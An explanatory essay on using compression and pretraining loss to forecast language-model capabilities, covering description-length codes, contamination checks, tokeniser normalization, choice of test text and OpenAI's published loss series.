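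| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech | Wikipedia, counting parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| PNG (an image format) | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 42.9 |
| FLAC (an audio format) | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 89.5 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Chinchilla, 1 billion | 11.3 | 62.2 | 24.9 | 211.3 |
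| Chinchilla, 7 billion | 10.2 | 54.7 | 23.6 | 1,410.2 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

The largest Chinchilla model beat PNG on images and FLAC on speech, although DeepMind had trained it mainly on text. The abstract gives lower figures, 43.4 percent for images and 16.4 percent for speech. Delétang and colleagues think it unlikely that the training data included images or recordings encoded as text. They attribute the result to in-context learning, in which a model learns a pattern from the first part of a sequence and uses it to predict the rest.

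The small transformer compressed Wikipedia better than LZMA2 did, but it more than doubled the size of the images and the speech. On those data, it gave the actual next byte less probability, on average, than random guessing would have. Testing on Wikipedia alone would not have revealed this weakness.

Testing on varied data therefore only partly answers the objection about cmix, because programmers can broaden a compressor by hand. Mahoney's PAQ, for example, has specialized models for several image formats and for executable code. These make it a better general compressor without giving it any new skill.

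The ranking reverses in the last column of the table, which counts the model's parameters as part of the compressed size. By that measure, one gigabyte of Wikipedia takes up 140 gigabytes when compressed with the largest Chinchilla model, and the transformer with 3.2 million parameters ranks first.

### When a large model pays for itself

The last column of that table uses a two-part code, which states the model first and then encodes the data with its help:

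L₂(x) = ℓ(M) + Σ −log₂ p_M(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

ℓ(M) is the number of bits needed to state the model M, and the sum is the total surprisal of the text under that model. The right-hand side of Solomonoff's bound has the same form. The minimum description length principle is to prefer the model with the smallest total, so a more complex model has to save at least as many bits on the data as it adds to ℓ(M).

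A large model can pass this test if there is enough data. Delétang and colleagues store each parameter in two bytes, so the largest Chinchilla model takes up 140 GB. Let D be the size of the text in gigabytes. Gzip compresses it to 0.323D, and the model compresses it to 0.083D plus the 140 GB for its own parameters. The two totals are equal when

0.323D = 0.083D + 140

D = 140 / 0.240 ≈ 583 GB

Counting its own size, the model therefore saves space only after compressing about 583 GB of text, assuming both compression rates stay the same on a larger collection. The threshold is 952 GB against LZMA2 and almost 6,000 GB against nncp. The nncp figure is probably too low, because nncp would keep learning from the extra text.

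The break-even point also depends on how the developer stores the parameters. Greene uses one byte per parameter, so the smallest Qwen3 model takes up 0.6 GB. It overtakes zstd, a newer relative of gzip, after 2.88 GB of news text. With two bytes per parameter, the model would need twice as much text to break even but would be no less capable.

The size of the collection even decides which model comes first. These are the totals for gzip and the three Chinchilla models at the rates above, in gigabytes:

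| Text to compress | gzip | 1 billion | 7 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GB | **0.3** | 2.1 | 14.1 | 140.1 |
| 100 GB | 32 | **13** | 24 | 148 |
| 2,000 GB | 646 | 228 | **218** | 306 |
| 10,000 GB | 3,230 | 1,132 | 1,034 | **970** |

Each of the four has the lowest total for one of the four sizes. Delétang and colleagues similarly conclude from their small transformers that every dataset has an optimal model size, beyond which extra parameters add more to the total than they save through better compression.

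Among large models, the amount of text needed to offset a difference in model size becomes impractical. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, an essay on Gwern Branwen's website, gives the example of a model that is one terabyte larger than another and saves an extra 0.01 bits per byte of text. It would have to compress about 800 terabytes of text to make up for the extra terabyte.

### Encoding a model without sending its parameters

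The storage size of a network greatly overstates how much it has learned. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) illustrates this with MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Suppose Bob has the images and Alice wants to tell him which digit each one shows. If every digit is equally likely, each label takes log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, and the full set takes about 199,000 bits.

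A neural network trained to read digits can predict nearly all the labels, so Alice could send Bob the network and a few corrections. But at 32 bits per parameter, the network alone takes more than 8.6 million bits, over 40 times as many as the labels would take without it.

A prequential code avoids sending the parameters at all:

1. Alice and Bob start with the same untrained network, the same random seed and the same training program.
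2. Alice encodes the next block of labels using the network's current predictions, and Bob decodes them with his copy.
3. Both train their copies on the labels they now share, in exactly the same way.
4. They repeat this until the end of the data, when both have the same trained network.

For a text, the length of this code is

L_preq(x) = c + Σ −log₂ pₜ₋₁(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where pₜ₋₁ is the model after training on everything before token t, and c is the small cost of the training program. With this method, Blier and Ollivier encoded the MNIST labels in 4,100 bits, about 2 percent of the cost without a model. The network that produced the code was 99.5 percent accurate on new images.

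Nncp works the same way. According to *Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, Bellard beat cmix on enwik9 with a 56-million-parameter version. At two bytes each, the parameters would take 112 MB, about as much as the whole compressed file. The current decompressor is only 0.6 MB because it contains the training program instead of the parameters, which it rebuilds as it decodes.

The Hutter Prize organizers recommend this approach for anyone who wants to enter a large neural network. They point out that it also penalizes rote learning, because memorizing the text so far doesn't help a model unless it improves the prediction of what comes next. The main disadvantage is that decompression is slow, because the recipient has to repeat the entire training run to read the file.

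### The area under the loss curve

Developers routinely plot a model's loss against the number of tokens it has trained on. If they use each piece of text only once and measure the loss before the model trains on that piece, each point on the curve is the code length per token for the next piece of text. Multiplying each loss by the number of tokens in its piece and adding up the results gives the length of the prequential code, which is the area under the curve.

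Suppose a model trains on four blocks of a million tokens each. Its average losses on the blocks are 8, 5, 4 and 3.5 bits per token, and its final loss is 3.4. The prequential code takes 20.5 million bits, the sum of the losses over the four blocks. The finished model would need 4 × 3.4 = 13.6 million bits for the same text. The difference of 6.9 million bits, or 0.86 MB, is an estimate of what the model learned. Given the same losses, this estimate would be the same for a network with a million parameters or a billion.

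Researchers used this decomposition in several papers in 2026. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) write the model's share as

|P| ≈ Σ (log 1/Pᵢ(Zᵢ) − log 1/P_M(Zᵢ))

where Zᵢ is a piece of training data, Pᵢ is the model just before it trains on that piece, and P_M is the final model. On the plot, this is the area between the loss curve and a horizontal line at the final loss. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses the same picture, and notes that an exact calculation would mean retraining a model from scratch for every new example. Researchers therefore work with blocks of data.

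Finzi and colleagues use this area to estimate a quantity they call epiplexity. They take the program with the smallest two-part code among all those that can predict the data within a fixed amount of computation. The length of that program is the epiplexity, and the number of bits still needed to encode the data is the data's time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity is meant to capture the structure that a learner with limited computing power can find in the data, while the entropy captures what still looks random to that learner.

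Their experiments with cellular automata show how epiplexity differs from final loss. A cellular automaton is a row of cells that changes step by step according to a simple rule, and they trained language models to predict the outcome after 48 steps. With rule 15, the loss fell quickly to a low level because there was little to learn. With rule 30, it hardly fell at all because the outcome was effectively random to the model. With rule 54, it kept falling slowly, and the estimated epiplexity was high. Ranking the models by final loss would put the rule 15 model first, although it had learned very little.

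Finzi and colleagues found something similar with chess. One set of models saw the moves of each game and then the final position. Another set saw the final position first and had to work out the moves, which is harder. The second set had higher loss but extracted more structure from the same games. They report that reordering data in this way can also improve performance on new tasks. These results are a reason not to compare losses on different data, but they don't show that loss is misleading when all the models are tested on the same held-out text.

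The area is only a rough estimate of a model's description length because it is the difference between two upper bounds and need not be an upper bound itself. Finzi and colleagues therefore also use a stricter method called requential coding, in which a student model trains on synthetic text from a teacher model. The sender transmits only enough information to reproduce that text, which takes few bits when the student's predictions are already close to the teacher's. The area-based prequential estimates were typically several times larger than the requential ones, although both methods tended to rank datasets similarly.

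### Does counting the model answer the objection?

Counting the model's size removes the advantage of storing the test text in the program, because moving the text there from the compressed file saves nothing. It also makes the comparison with gzip fairer. Gzip's decompressor is under 39 kilobytes and contains no information about English, whereas Chinchilla has 140 GB of parameters trained on other text.

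But counting the model's size makes cmix look even better, when the objection was that it compresses well and still can't do anything. On enwik9, cmix's total is 108 MB, compared with more than 140 GB for the largest Chinchilla model. A forecaster who ranked them by description length would conclude that cmix was far more capable. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* says that a model like GPT-5 is "stupider than a cat" under the prize's literal objective.

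A model can't have stored text written after its training ended, so testing on such text is an easier way to prevent storage. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* therefore suggests replacing the size rule with a test on future edits to Wikipedia. The prize's organizers distrust separate test sets because the test text might leak or closely resemble the training text. This worry is serious for old text but much less so for text newer than the model.

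The size penalty is also arbitrary, because it depends on how much text the evaluator chooses to compress. Spread over a terabyte of text, Chinchilla's 140 GB adds 1.12 bits per byte, more than the 0.66 bits per byte for the compressed text itself. Over a thousand terabytes, it adds only 0.001. The penalty can therefore outweigh the differences in loss between models or have almost no effect on the comparison.

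A worse problem for forecasting dangerous capabilities is that the penalty is unrelated to hazard. If two models trained on the same text have the same loss, a two-part code rates the larger one as weaker, although the results of Du and colleagues suggest they would perform about equally well. If a regulator required safety tests for any model whose description length fell below some value, a developer could avoid the tests by making the model bigger.

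A prequential code doesn't penalize size, but it's hard to use for comparing companies. Each developer's loss curve covers its own training text, so a fair comparison would require every developer to train a model from scratch on a common text. The code length also includes the losses from the beginning of training, when every network predicts badly. Two models could end up equally capable and still have different code lengths because one learned more slowly at first.

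Neither code reflects what post-training adds. Fine-tuning changes the parameters' values but usually not their number, so an agent takes up as much space as its base model. It may also predict arbitrary text less well, so its two-part description length could go up while it becomes better at hacking.

So counting description length doesn't answer the objection. A better response is to claim less for compression. Huang and colleagues found their correlation among base models, all trained on large amounts of text, so it implies nothing about what gzip or cmix should be able to do. These compressors' lack of ability is therefore evidence against the broader idea that anything that compresses text well must be intelligent, but not against the correlation.

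The narrower claim offers less assurance about systems built in new ways. For example, a developer could combine a language model's predictions with those of cmix. The combination might compress long documents slightly better, but it would be no more dangerous than the language model alone.

### The case for measuring learning

A defender of description length could concede all this and say that it should be used to measure learning. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, give this idea some theoretical support. They study the regret of a prequential code, which is the code's length minus the length of the same data under the final model. They prove that when a network fits its training data almost perfectly, the code's expected regret is an upper bound on the description length of the network's trained parameters. This bound limits how much worse the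 network can do on new data than on its training data.

In their experiments on two standard sets of labelled images, regret correlated with this gap in performance at 0.9 or higher. That makes regret useful if all the data went into training. A forecaster with fresh held-out text needs regret less, because held-out loss already measures how well the model predicts new data.

The most promising reply applies prequential coding to fine-tuning. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) does this to distinguish bringing out a skill that a model already has from teaching it a new one. The two can look identical in ordinary tests, because models with and without the skill may both fail at first and succeed after fine-tuning. The difference matters because someone with few resources may be able to bring out a hidden skill, whereas teaching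 a new one takes more information.

Their measure adds up the cost of each training answer just before the model learns from it, then subtracts what the same number of new answers would cost the finished model:

EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n × L_test(θ*)

ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) is the surprisal of answer yᵢ to question xᵢ before the model trains on it. L_test(θ*) is the finished model's average loss on held-out answers, and n is the number of training answers.

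Suppose evaluators fine-tune two models on the same 1,000 answers, and both start at 20 bits per answer and finish at 5. The first reaches 5 bits within ten answers, so its excess description length is at most 10 × 15 = 150 bits. The second improves steadily throughout, so its excess is about 1,000 × 7.5 = 7,500 bits. The first model probably had most of the skill already, and a user with only a few examples could bring it out. Comparing the models' losses before and after fine-tuning would not reveal this difference.

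This would be useful to know about a hazardous skill, but the measure has important limits. Donoway and colleagues develop it with proofs and toy models. They define it for supervised learning, in which a model trains on given answers, so it doesn't directly apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. They also warn that a model may improve quickly at first just because it is learning the answer format, which could make a missing skill look like a hidden one. Unlike held-out loss, the measure also needs an answer key for every hazardous skill that evaluators want to check.

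## Contamination, tokenisers and the choice of test text

A model's held-out loss can fall without any gain in ability. The model may have trained on the test text, its tokeniser may split that text into more pieces, or the text may resemble its training data. Any of these can shift the loss by more than the gap between two competing models.

### Two kinds of leak

Contamination can affect both quantities that forecasters compare. If the compression text leaks into the training data, the model partly memorizes it and needs fewer bits per character, which puts the model below the fitted line on a plot of benchmark scores against bits per character. If benchmark questions leak, the model's score rises and puts it above the line.

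Leaks that affect models at random add scatter and weaken the correlation. Leaks that mostly affect the strongest models are harder to notice, and this pattern is plausible because larger models memorize more. The table below uses the slope of 1.4 points per 0.01 bits per character from Huang and colleagues' knowledge line. It compares a weak model at 0.60 bits per character with a strong one at 0.55, and assumes that leaked text takes almost no bits to encode.

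| What leaked to the strong model | Gap in bits per character | Gap in score, in points | Points per 0.01 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.050 | 7 | 1.4 |
| 4 percent of the compression text | 0.072 | 7 | 1.0 |
| Benchmark answers worth 5 points | 0.050 | 12 | 2.4 |
| Both | 0.072 | 12 | 1.7 |

If only the test text had leaked, a forecaster who extended the line would underestimate the gain from the next drop in loss. If only the benchmark answers had leaked, the forecaster would overestimate it. If both had leaked, the slope would be fairly close to the true one, and the plot would show no sign of either leak.

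### Detecting leaked questions

Huang and colleagues checked their benchmarks with the MIN-K% PROB test. For each question, the evaluator averages the surprisal of the k percent of tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability. Huang and colleagues set k to 20. Unfamiliar text nearly always contains a few unlikely tokens, such as a name or a number, but a model that has memorized the text gives even those a high probability.

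Suppose a question has ten tokens, and the two least likely are a name and a number. A model that has not trained on the question might give them probabilities of 1/100 and 1/200, for a score (the average negative natural log) of 4.95. A model that has trained on it might give them 1/4 and 1/3, for a score of 1.24.

Alibaba's Qwen models had far lower scores than all the others on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH, which suggested that they had trained on the practice problems from both sets and on the test problems from MATH. They also did better on the mathematics benchmarks than their compression predicted, as one would expect after such a leak. Leaving them out of the mathematics fit was reasonable, but the correlation of −0.953 therefore describes only the models that passed the check.

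MIN-K% PROB has no natural cutoff for contamination, because a better model also gives higher probabilities to names and numbers it has never seen in that context. Evaluators therefore have to look for outliers among similar models, which they would not find if every developer had trained on the same leaked questions.

Some benchmark designers also put a long random string, called a canary, in their files. A model that gives the canary a high probability has almost certainly trained on a copy of the file. But a developer could train on a copy of the questions without the canary, and the check would find nothing.

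### Keeping the compression text clean

The simplest defence against contamination is to test on text written after the models' training ended. Huang and colleagues did this because companies rarely disclose their training data, so outsiders can't search it for matches. But new text often contains old text. A news story quotes an earlier one, and a new software project may include a years-old library and its licence.

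Recent test text can also favour some models over others. If evaluators test on code from late 2026, a model whose training ended that summer will have more of the current libraries in its training data than one whose training ended two years earlier. Part of its lower loss will come from newer knowledge rather than greater skill. New text may also include AI output, which a model from the same family as the one that wrote it could predict unusually well.

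Removing near-duplicates from the test set reduces contamination from copied text. A typical method splits each document into overlapping runs of words and discards any test document that shares too many of them with the training data. This catches a copied licence but may miss a paraphrase or a translation. It also requires access to the training data, so usually only the developer can do it.

A developer can avoid much of this trouble by testing on private text. According to Weights & Biases, which sells software for tracking AI experiments, the GPT-4.5 team relied on text such as OpenAI's internal code repository, which the team kept out of the training data. Little of this code should appear on public websites, but outsiders can't inspect it or repeat the measurement. Files from the same company also tend to share conventions and copied functions, so training on some of its code could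 make the rest easier to predict.

Even clean test text becomes less reliable when teams repeatedly use it to choose training recipes. If a team tries a hundred recipes and keeps the one with the lowest loss on a set of files, it has partly selected for luck on those files. A second test set that nobody uses for such choices would show how large this effect is.

### Training for the test

Scores can also rise without leaked questions if developers train on material that resembles the test. Huang and colleagues describe a case in which adding multiple-choice questions to the training data raised scores on multiple-choice benchmarks such as MMLU by over ten points. Scores on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce its own answer, did not change. To reduce this effect, they gave models the MMLU questions without the answer options and checked which option each model gave the highest probability.

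They also suspect that the DeepSeek-Coder models, which scored well above the line on two sets of short Python exercises, had trained on private data made for such tasks. They had no reliable way to check, because MIN-K% PROB can flag the test questions themselves but not thousands of new questions in the same style.

Developers can tune a model to benchmarks without intending to, by trying several mixtures of training data and keeping the one with the best benchmark scores. The practice is legitimate and probably unavoidable, but it distorts comparisons between model families. One family may look more capable than another only because its developer prepared it more thoroughly for the benchmarks.

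The remedy is to give every model the same large amount of training on the task before testing it. This restores a clearer relationship between scale and scores, and makes large models' scores easier to predict from those of much smaller models. Xuyang and colleagues used a milder version in their study of code, called format annealing, which trained models only in how to lay out their answers.

Seemingly sudden jumps in skill also tend to fade as models train on the task, so a threshold such as the loss of 2.2 that Du and colleagues found for MMLU may partly reflect the models' familiarity with exam questions. Fine-tuning a model on a hazardous task could therefore bring out the skill at a higher loss than tests of models without that training would suggest.

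### Converting between tokenisers

Tokenisers cause a more mechanical problem, most of which can be solved exactly. Suppose models A and B each need 4,800 bits to encode a 6,000-byte passage, but B's tokeniser splits it into 30 percent more tokens.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 1,500 | 1,950 |
| Total bits | 4,800 | 4,800 |
| Loss per token | 2.22 | 1.71 |
| Perplexity | 9.2 | 5.5 |
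| Bits per byte | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The conversion from loss to bits per byte is

bits per byte = (loss × number of tokens) / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

For model B, this is 1.71 × 1,950 / (0.693 × 6,000) = 0.80. Each character in plain English text takes one byte, but a Chinese character usually takes three, so evaluators who compare languages need to state which unit they use.

Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a naive comparison of loss per token would put them closer to any fixed limit on loss. For example, if an Anthropic model predicted OpenAI's test code exactly as well as an OpenAI model with a loss of 0.80, but used 20 percent more tokens, its loss would be 0.67. That is already below the window of 0.68 to 0.70 in which OpenAI's chief scientist, in the passage Davidmanheim quotes, expects further transformative capabilities.

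Several OpenAI employees replied that they were not making a specific proposal and that the adjustment was not hard. The arithmetic is indeed easy, but Davidmanheim's complaint is that a good-faith proposal shouldn't leave other companies to explain why the rule needs adjusting to be fair.

Kaplan has since published Anthropic's loss curve, in a separate chart from OpenAI's. Converting both curves to bits per byte would not make them comparable if the companies used different test text, and OpenAI's test text comes from its own codebase.

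The same problem can arise within one company's series of models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the cl100k tokeniser, and GPT-4o used the newer o200k. Don't Worry About the Vase notes a concern that OpenAI's published losses may not correct for the switch.

The newer tokeniser has about twice as many possible tokens, which usually means fewer and longer tokens for the same text. If it produced 3 percent fewer on OpenAI's code, a model with a loss of 0.90 under the old tokeniser would have a measured loss of about 0.93 under the new one. That increase is larger than the 0.022 by which Cotra and colleagues estimate OpenAI's loss fell in a typical year before 2026. Because an uncorrected switch would make the newer models look worse than they are, it can't explain the much faster fall in 2026, unless OpenAI changed its tokeniser again to one that produces more tokens for the same text.

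### A tokeniser-normalized benchmark

Taylor and McCoy measured how much tokenisers matter in practice, in a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. Their Weighted Perplexity Benchmark converts each model's perplexity to what it would be if the same total loss were spread over the number of tokens that Llama 3's tokeniser produces:

normalized perplexity = (perplexity)^(n_B / n_A)

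where n_B is the number of tokens from the model's own tokeniser and n_A the number from Llama 3's. They applied this to 18 base models from five families, using WikiText-2, a standard sample of Wikipedia articles. Llama 3 cut the text into 288,768 tokens, and Mixtral cut it into 13.8 percent more.

The correction changed perplexity by up to 21.6 percent and swapped four pairs of neighbours in the ranking. Three of those pairs are below.

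| Model | Tokens | Perplexity | Normalized perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 328,704 | **4.10** | 4.99 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 294,912 | 4.74 | **4.90** |
| Qwen 3 30B-A3B | 299,008 | **6.26** | 6.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 288,768 | 6.40 | **6.40** |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 299,008 | **9.80** | 10.63 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 288,768 | 10.20 | **10.20** |

The rest of the order stayed the same, because the gaps between most of the models were larger than the differences their tokenisers caused. Competing leading models are likely to be closer together, so comparing them without correcting for tokenisers is more likely to give the wrong order.

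Taylor and McCoy point out that they used only one dataset. This matters because a tokeniser that cuts English prose into 14 percent more tokens than another may have a different ratio on Python code, so evaluators need to recount tokens for each test text.

WikiText-2 is also old and public, so most of these models have probably trained on the articles in it. Taylor and McCoy found that Llama 4 Scout had a higher normalized perplexity than Llama 3.2 3B, although it uses over five times as many parameters for each token. They take this as a sign of an inefficient design. But Scout may have memorized less of Wikipedia, and correcting for the tokeniser can't show which explanation is right.

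The correction leaves out one small effect. A model can usually write the same string in several ways, for example as the single token "cat" or as "c" followed by "at". If it gives a probability of 0.20 to the single token and 0.01 to the pair, the true probability of the string is 0.21, which corresponds to 2.25 bits. The standard calculation counts only the single token and gives 2.32 bits. Adding up the probabilities of all the splits would remove the error, but Taylor and McCoy note that it takes much more computation.

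### How the choice of text changes the ranking

Bits per byte puts two models on the same scale, but the result still depends on the test text. Suppose one model needs 0.80 bits per byte on code and 1.00 on biology papers, and another needs 0.90 on both. On an equal mixture, they tie at 0.90. On a mixture that is four-fifths code, the first model does better, with 0.84 against 0.90.

Evaluators had commonly reported a single perplexity for a large body of held-out data, even though it contained many kinds of language, so Magnusson and colleagues divided their 2023 benchmark, Paloma, into 546 domains of English and code. Paloma includes separate results for the top 100 communities on Reddit, such as one about depression, and for individual programming languages. These results can reveal that a model is weak in a particular domain even if it does well on average.

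Code in languages that make programmers declare the type of each variable, such as Java, tends to have lower perplexity than code in languages that don't. The same model could therefore have a lower loss on a test set with more Java.

Huang and colleagues deliberately mismatched texts and benchmarks to see how much this affects forecasts. They compared mathematics scores with compression of web pages, and knowledge scores with compression of code. Both correlations were much weaker than with matching text. A closer match can also help within a field. Among their coding benchmarks, the correlation was strongest (−0.946) for a set of data science problems, and they think this is because their GitHub sample consisted mostly of data science and machine learning projects.

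Huang and colleagues also had models solve school mathematics problems by writing short programs, which takes skill in both mathematics and coding. Compression of a mixture of Python code and mathematics papers predicted the scores better than compression of either alone. Someone forecasting help with biological weapons might likewise need a mixture of virology papers and laboratory protocols, but nobody knows in advance which mixture would work best. Huang and colleagues leave open how to choose a text automatically, even for ordinary benchmarks.

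### The dispute over measuring on code

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's published curve is an artefact of measurement. Developers have emphasised code more in recent models, so a test on code could show faster progress than a test on other text. Raschka expects some future pretraining gains to come from working out how much code to include in the training data.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of training methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. They treated it as obvious that loss on a fixed text would not be a fair comparison, because the training data varied. They used ten fairly easy benchmarks instead, which gave noisier results.

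Researchers found that better data had reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, compared with 3.7 for better models and training methods. If the same is true at larger scales, changes in training data are central to progress, and a forecaster who relies on loss can't treat them as a minor complication.

Ivanov replies to Ord with data from 19 open-weight reasoning models. He measured their base models' perplexity on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, using three datasets for each. All the text was newer than any of the models' training data, and he corrected for differences between tokenisers. The three sets of results correlated strongly, and his estimate of how fast models improve at a fixed perplexity hardly depended on which one he used. He concludes that measuring on code probably doesn't matter much.

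This is good evidence that results on code are not completely different from results on other text. But Ivanov's models range from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and larger models tend to predict every kind of text better, which would by itself produce a strong correlation. He also reports that correlations between individual datasets were sometimes weaker, and OpenAI's test text is more like one dataset than a mixture.

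His models came out between January 2025 and July 2026, whereas OpenAI's series goes back to GPT-3.5. A gradual shift toward code over those years could have bent OpenAI's curve without affecting his results much. OpenAI could largely settle the question by publishing losses for the same models on text other than code.

Even if Ord is right, the lower loss may still reflect a real improvement, because a model that trains on more code usually gets better at coding. But it doesn't imply an equal improvement in everything else. A test on code may even be the better choice for forecasting cyberattack capabilities or the automation of AI research, but it could easily give a false alarm or miss a real danger when the concern is biological weapons.

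### Context length

A model predicts text better when it can see more of the preceding text, especially in code, where the same names keep recurring. Suppose a model's loss is 1.2 on the first 500 tokens it reads and 0.8 on the rest. If the evaluator cuts a file into pieces of 1,000 tokens, and the model starts each piece with no context, the average loss is 1.0. With pieces of 10,000 tokens, it is 0.82. This difference of 0.18, from the same model, is nearly as large as the entire fall in OpenAI's series.

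Evaluators therefore need to give every model the same context, as Huang and colleagues did with their window of 1,900 tokens. But the amount of text in a token varies between tokenisers, so on WikiText-2 a 1,900-token window would cover about 12 percent less text for Mixtral than for Llama 3. Setting the window in bytes would avoid this.

A short window also hides real differences in ability, and Huang and colleagues left long-context tasks for later work. An agent searching a large codebase for a security flaw may have to connect details many thousands of tokens apart. If a new model were better only at this, its loss in a short window would hardly change. Reporting loss at several context lengths would let evaluators compare models fairly without missing such gains.

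### Sample size and the unknown floor

OpenAI acknowledges that it has little held-out data, according to Don't Worry About the Vase. Huang and colleagues tested how much text is enough by varying their sample of web pages from 50,000 characters to 100 million. The correlation between compression and knowledge scores strengthened until about three million characters, then levelled off. That is three or four long books, so most developers could collect enough public text.

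A small sample is less of a problem for comparing two models than for measuring how well either predicts code in general. Suppose the test set has 100 files, and a model's loss has a standard deviation of 0.3 across files. The standard error of its average loss is 0.3/√100 = 0.03. But a file that is hard for one model is usually hard for another. If the difference between the two models' losses has a standard deviation of only 0.05, the standard error of the average difference is 0.005. Testing a series of models on the same files can therefore show a trend fairly precisely, even if those files are unrepresentative of other code.

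The remaining uncertainty is the entropy of the text, the floor below which no model's average loss can fall. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list the unknown floor among the difficulties that Pachocki himself raised. Suppose loss falls from 0.80 to 0.70. That is a third of the possible reduction if the floor is 0.50, but two-thirds if it is 0.65, so the same drop could mean something quite different for ability.

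The floor also varies between texts. Software projects often contain hashes, which are random-looking strings of characters used to identify files. A common type carries 256 bits, which no model can predict without having seen the hash or computing it from the file. One such hash in a file of 10,000 bytes adds about 0.026 bits per byte to the floor. The same model would therefore have different losses on two test sets with different numbers of hashes, and a limit set on one would not apply to the other.

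Larsen and colleagues are not very worried about comparisons between companies, because they think a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset. That would solve the problem of different test texts, and reporting in bits per byte would solve most of the tokeniser problem. The third party would also have to replace the text from time to time to prevent leaks. Each new version would have a different floor, so the third party would need to run some older models on both the old and new versions to measure how far the scale had moved.

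## What the companies' published loss curves show

Leading AI companies rarely publish the losses of their own base models, so most research on loss and ability has relied on public models or small ones built for the purpose. OpenAI's November 2026 series and Anthropic's December 2026 curve are exceptions. They are relevant to forecasting both when a company will reach a given loss and what a model with that loss will be able to do, two questions that are easy to confuse.

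### The levels in OpenAI's series

The series runs from GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in 2022, to GPT-6.2 Astra and a newer internal model. OpenAI tested every model on the same files from its own codebase. Pachocki associates several levels of loss with abilities. News reports such as overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) summarize these associations.

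The last two columns of the table follow from the loss alone. One is the typical probability the model gives the next token (a geometric mean, equal to e^−loss). The other is the compressed size of code that GPT-4 would compress to 100 KB, assuming the same number of tokens.

| Loss | Model or ability | Typical probability | Compressed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation, the basis of the first ChatGPT | 37% | 109 KB |
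| 0.91 | GPT-4 | 40% | 100 KB |
| Below 0.8 | Advances in cybersecurity and mathematics | Above 45% | Under 88 KB |
| 0.76 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems | 47% | 84 KB |
| 0.68–0.70 | Further transformative capabilities (expected) | 50% | 76 KB |

Loss changes much less than the models' abilities do. Between GPT-4 and a model that could solve open problems in mathematics, the typical probability assigned to the correct token rose by only seven percentage points. At a loss of 0.69 nats per token, a model would be about as uncertain of each token, on average, as of a coin toss, but there is no known reason why a new ability should appear at that level.

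The loss fell unevenly between these levels. GPT-4o had a loss of about 0.904, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Anthropic's reply. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, had losses of about 0.904 and 0.902. GPT-4.5, a larger model, reached 0.876.

But GPT-5.2's loss was still close to that of GPT-4, a model almost three years older, as Don't Worry About the Vase points out. The loss began falling again with GPT-5.3 and was much lower by GPT-6.2. On this reading, apart from the extra size of GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Anyone who took the plateau in loss for a plateau in ability would have missed most of that progress.

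### Pachocki's own caveats

Pachocki names four difficulties with his proposal, which Larsen and colleagues list:

- **Comparison.** It is hard to compare losses across companies, which use different tokenisers and test texts.
- **Distance from evaluations.** Loss is remote from tests that a developer can act on. A value of 0.76 doesn't tell a security team which attacks to prepare for.
- **Advances outside pretraining.** Loss leaves these out. Pachocki notes that chain-of-thought reasoning, the working that a model writes before its answer, does not lower it.
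- **Unknown floor.** Nobody knows how far the loss can fall.

A shared test text would make the models' losses easier to compare, but it wouldn't bring loss closer to evaluations people can act on or make it reflect advances outside pretraining. The unknown floor mainly affects forecasts of the loss itself.

### The break in early 2026

Cotra and colleagues fitted the series with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Before that date the loss falls by about 0.022 a year, and afterward by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. They left OpenAI's internal model out of the fit.

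The figure of seven is uncertain. METR's updated analysis puts the speed-up at roughly four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). The steep part covers only nine months and a handful of models, so moving the bend or dropping a single model could change the slope considerably.

Even so, the change is large. Over nine months, the old rate would have lowered the loss by 0.017 and the new rate by 0.117. A forecaster who extended the old line in February 2026 would have been wrong by 0.1, which is two-thirds of the fall from GPT-4's loss to 0.76.

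Scaling laws also suggest that the decline should slow, but it sped up at the break. In the usual formula, which Gadre and colleagues used, each tenfold increase in training compute removes a fixed fraction of the loss above the floor, so the drops get smaller as the loss approaches the floor. For the decline to speed up, OpenAI must have increased its compute faster than before, got more out of the same compute through better data and methods, or measured something that exaggerates recent progress.

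### Catching up or speeding up

A forecaster needs to know which of these happened, because some causes would continue and others would run out.

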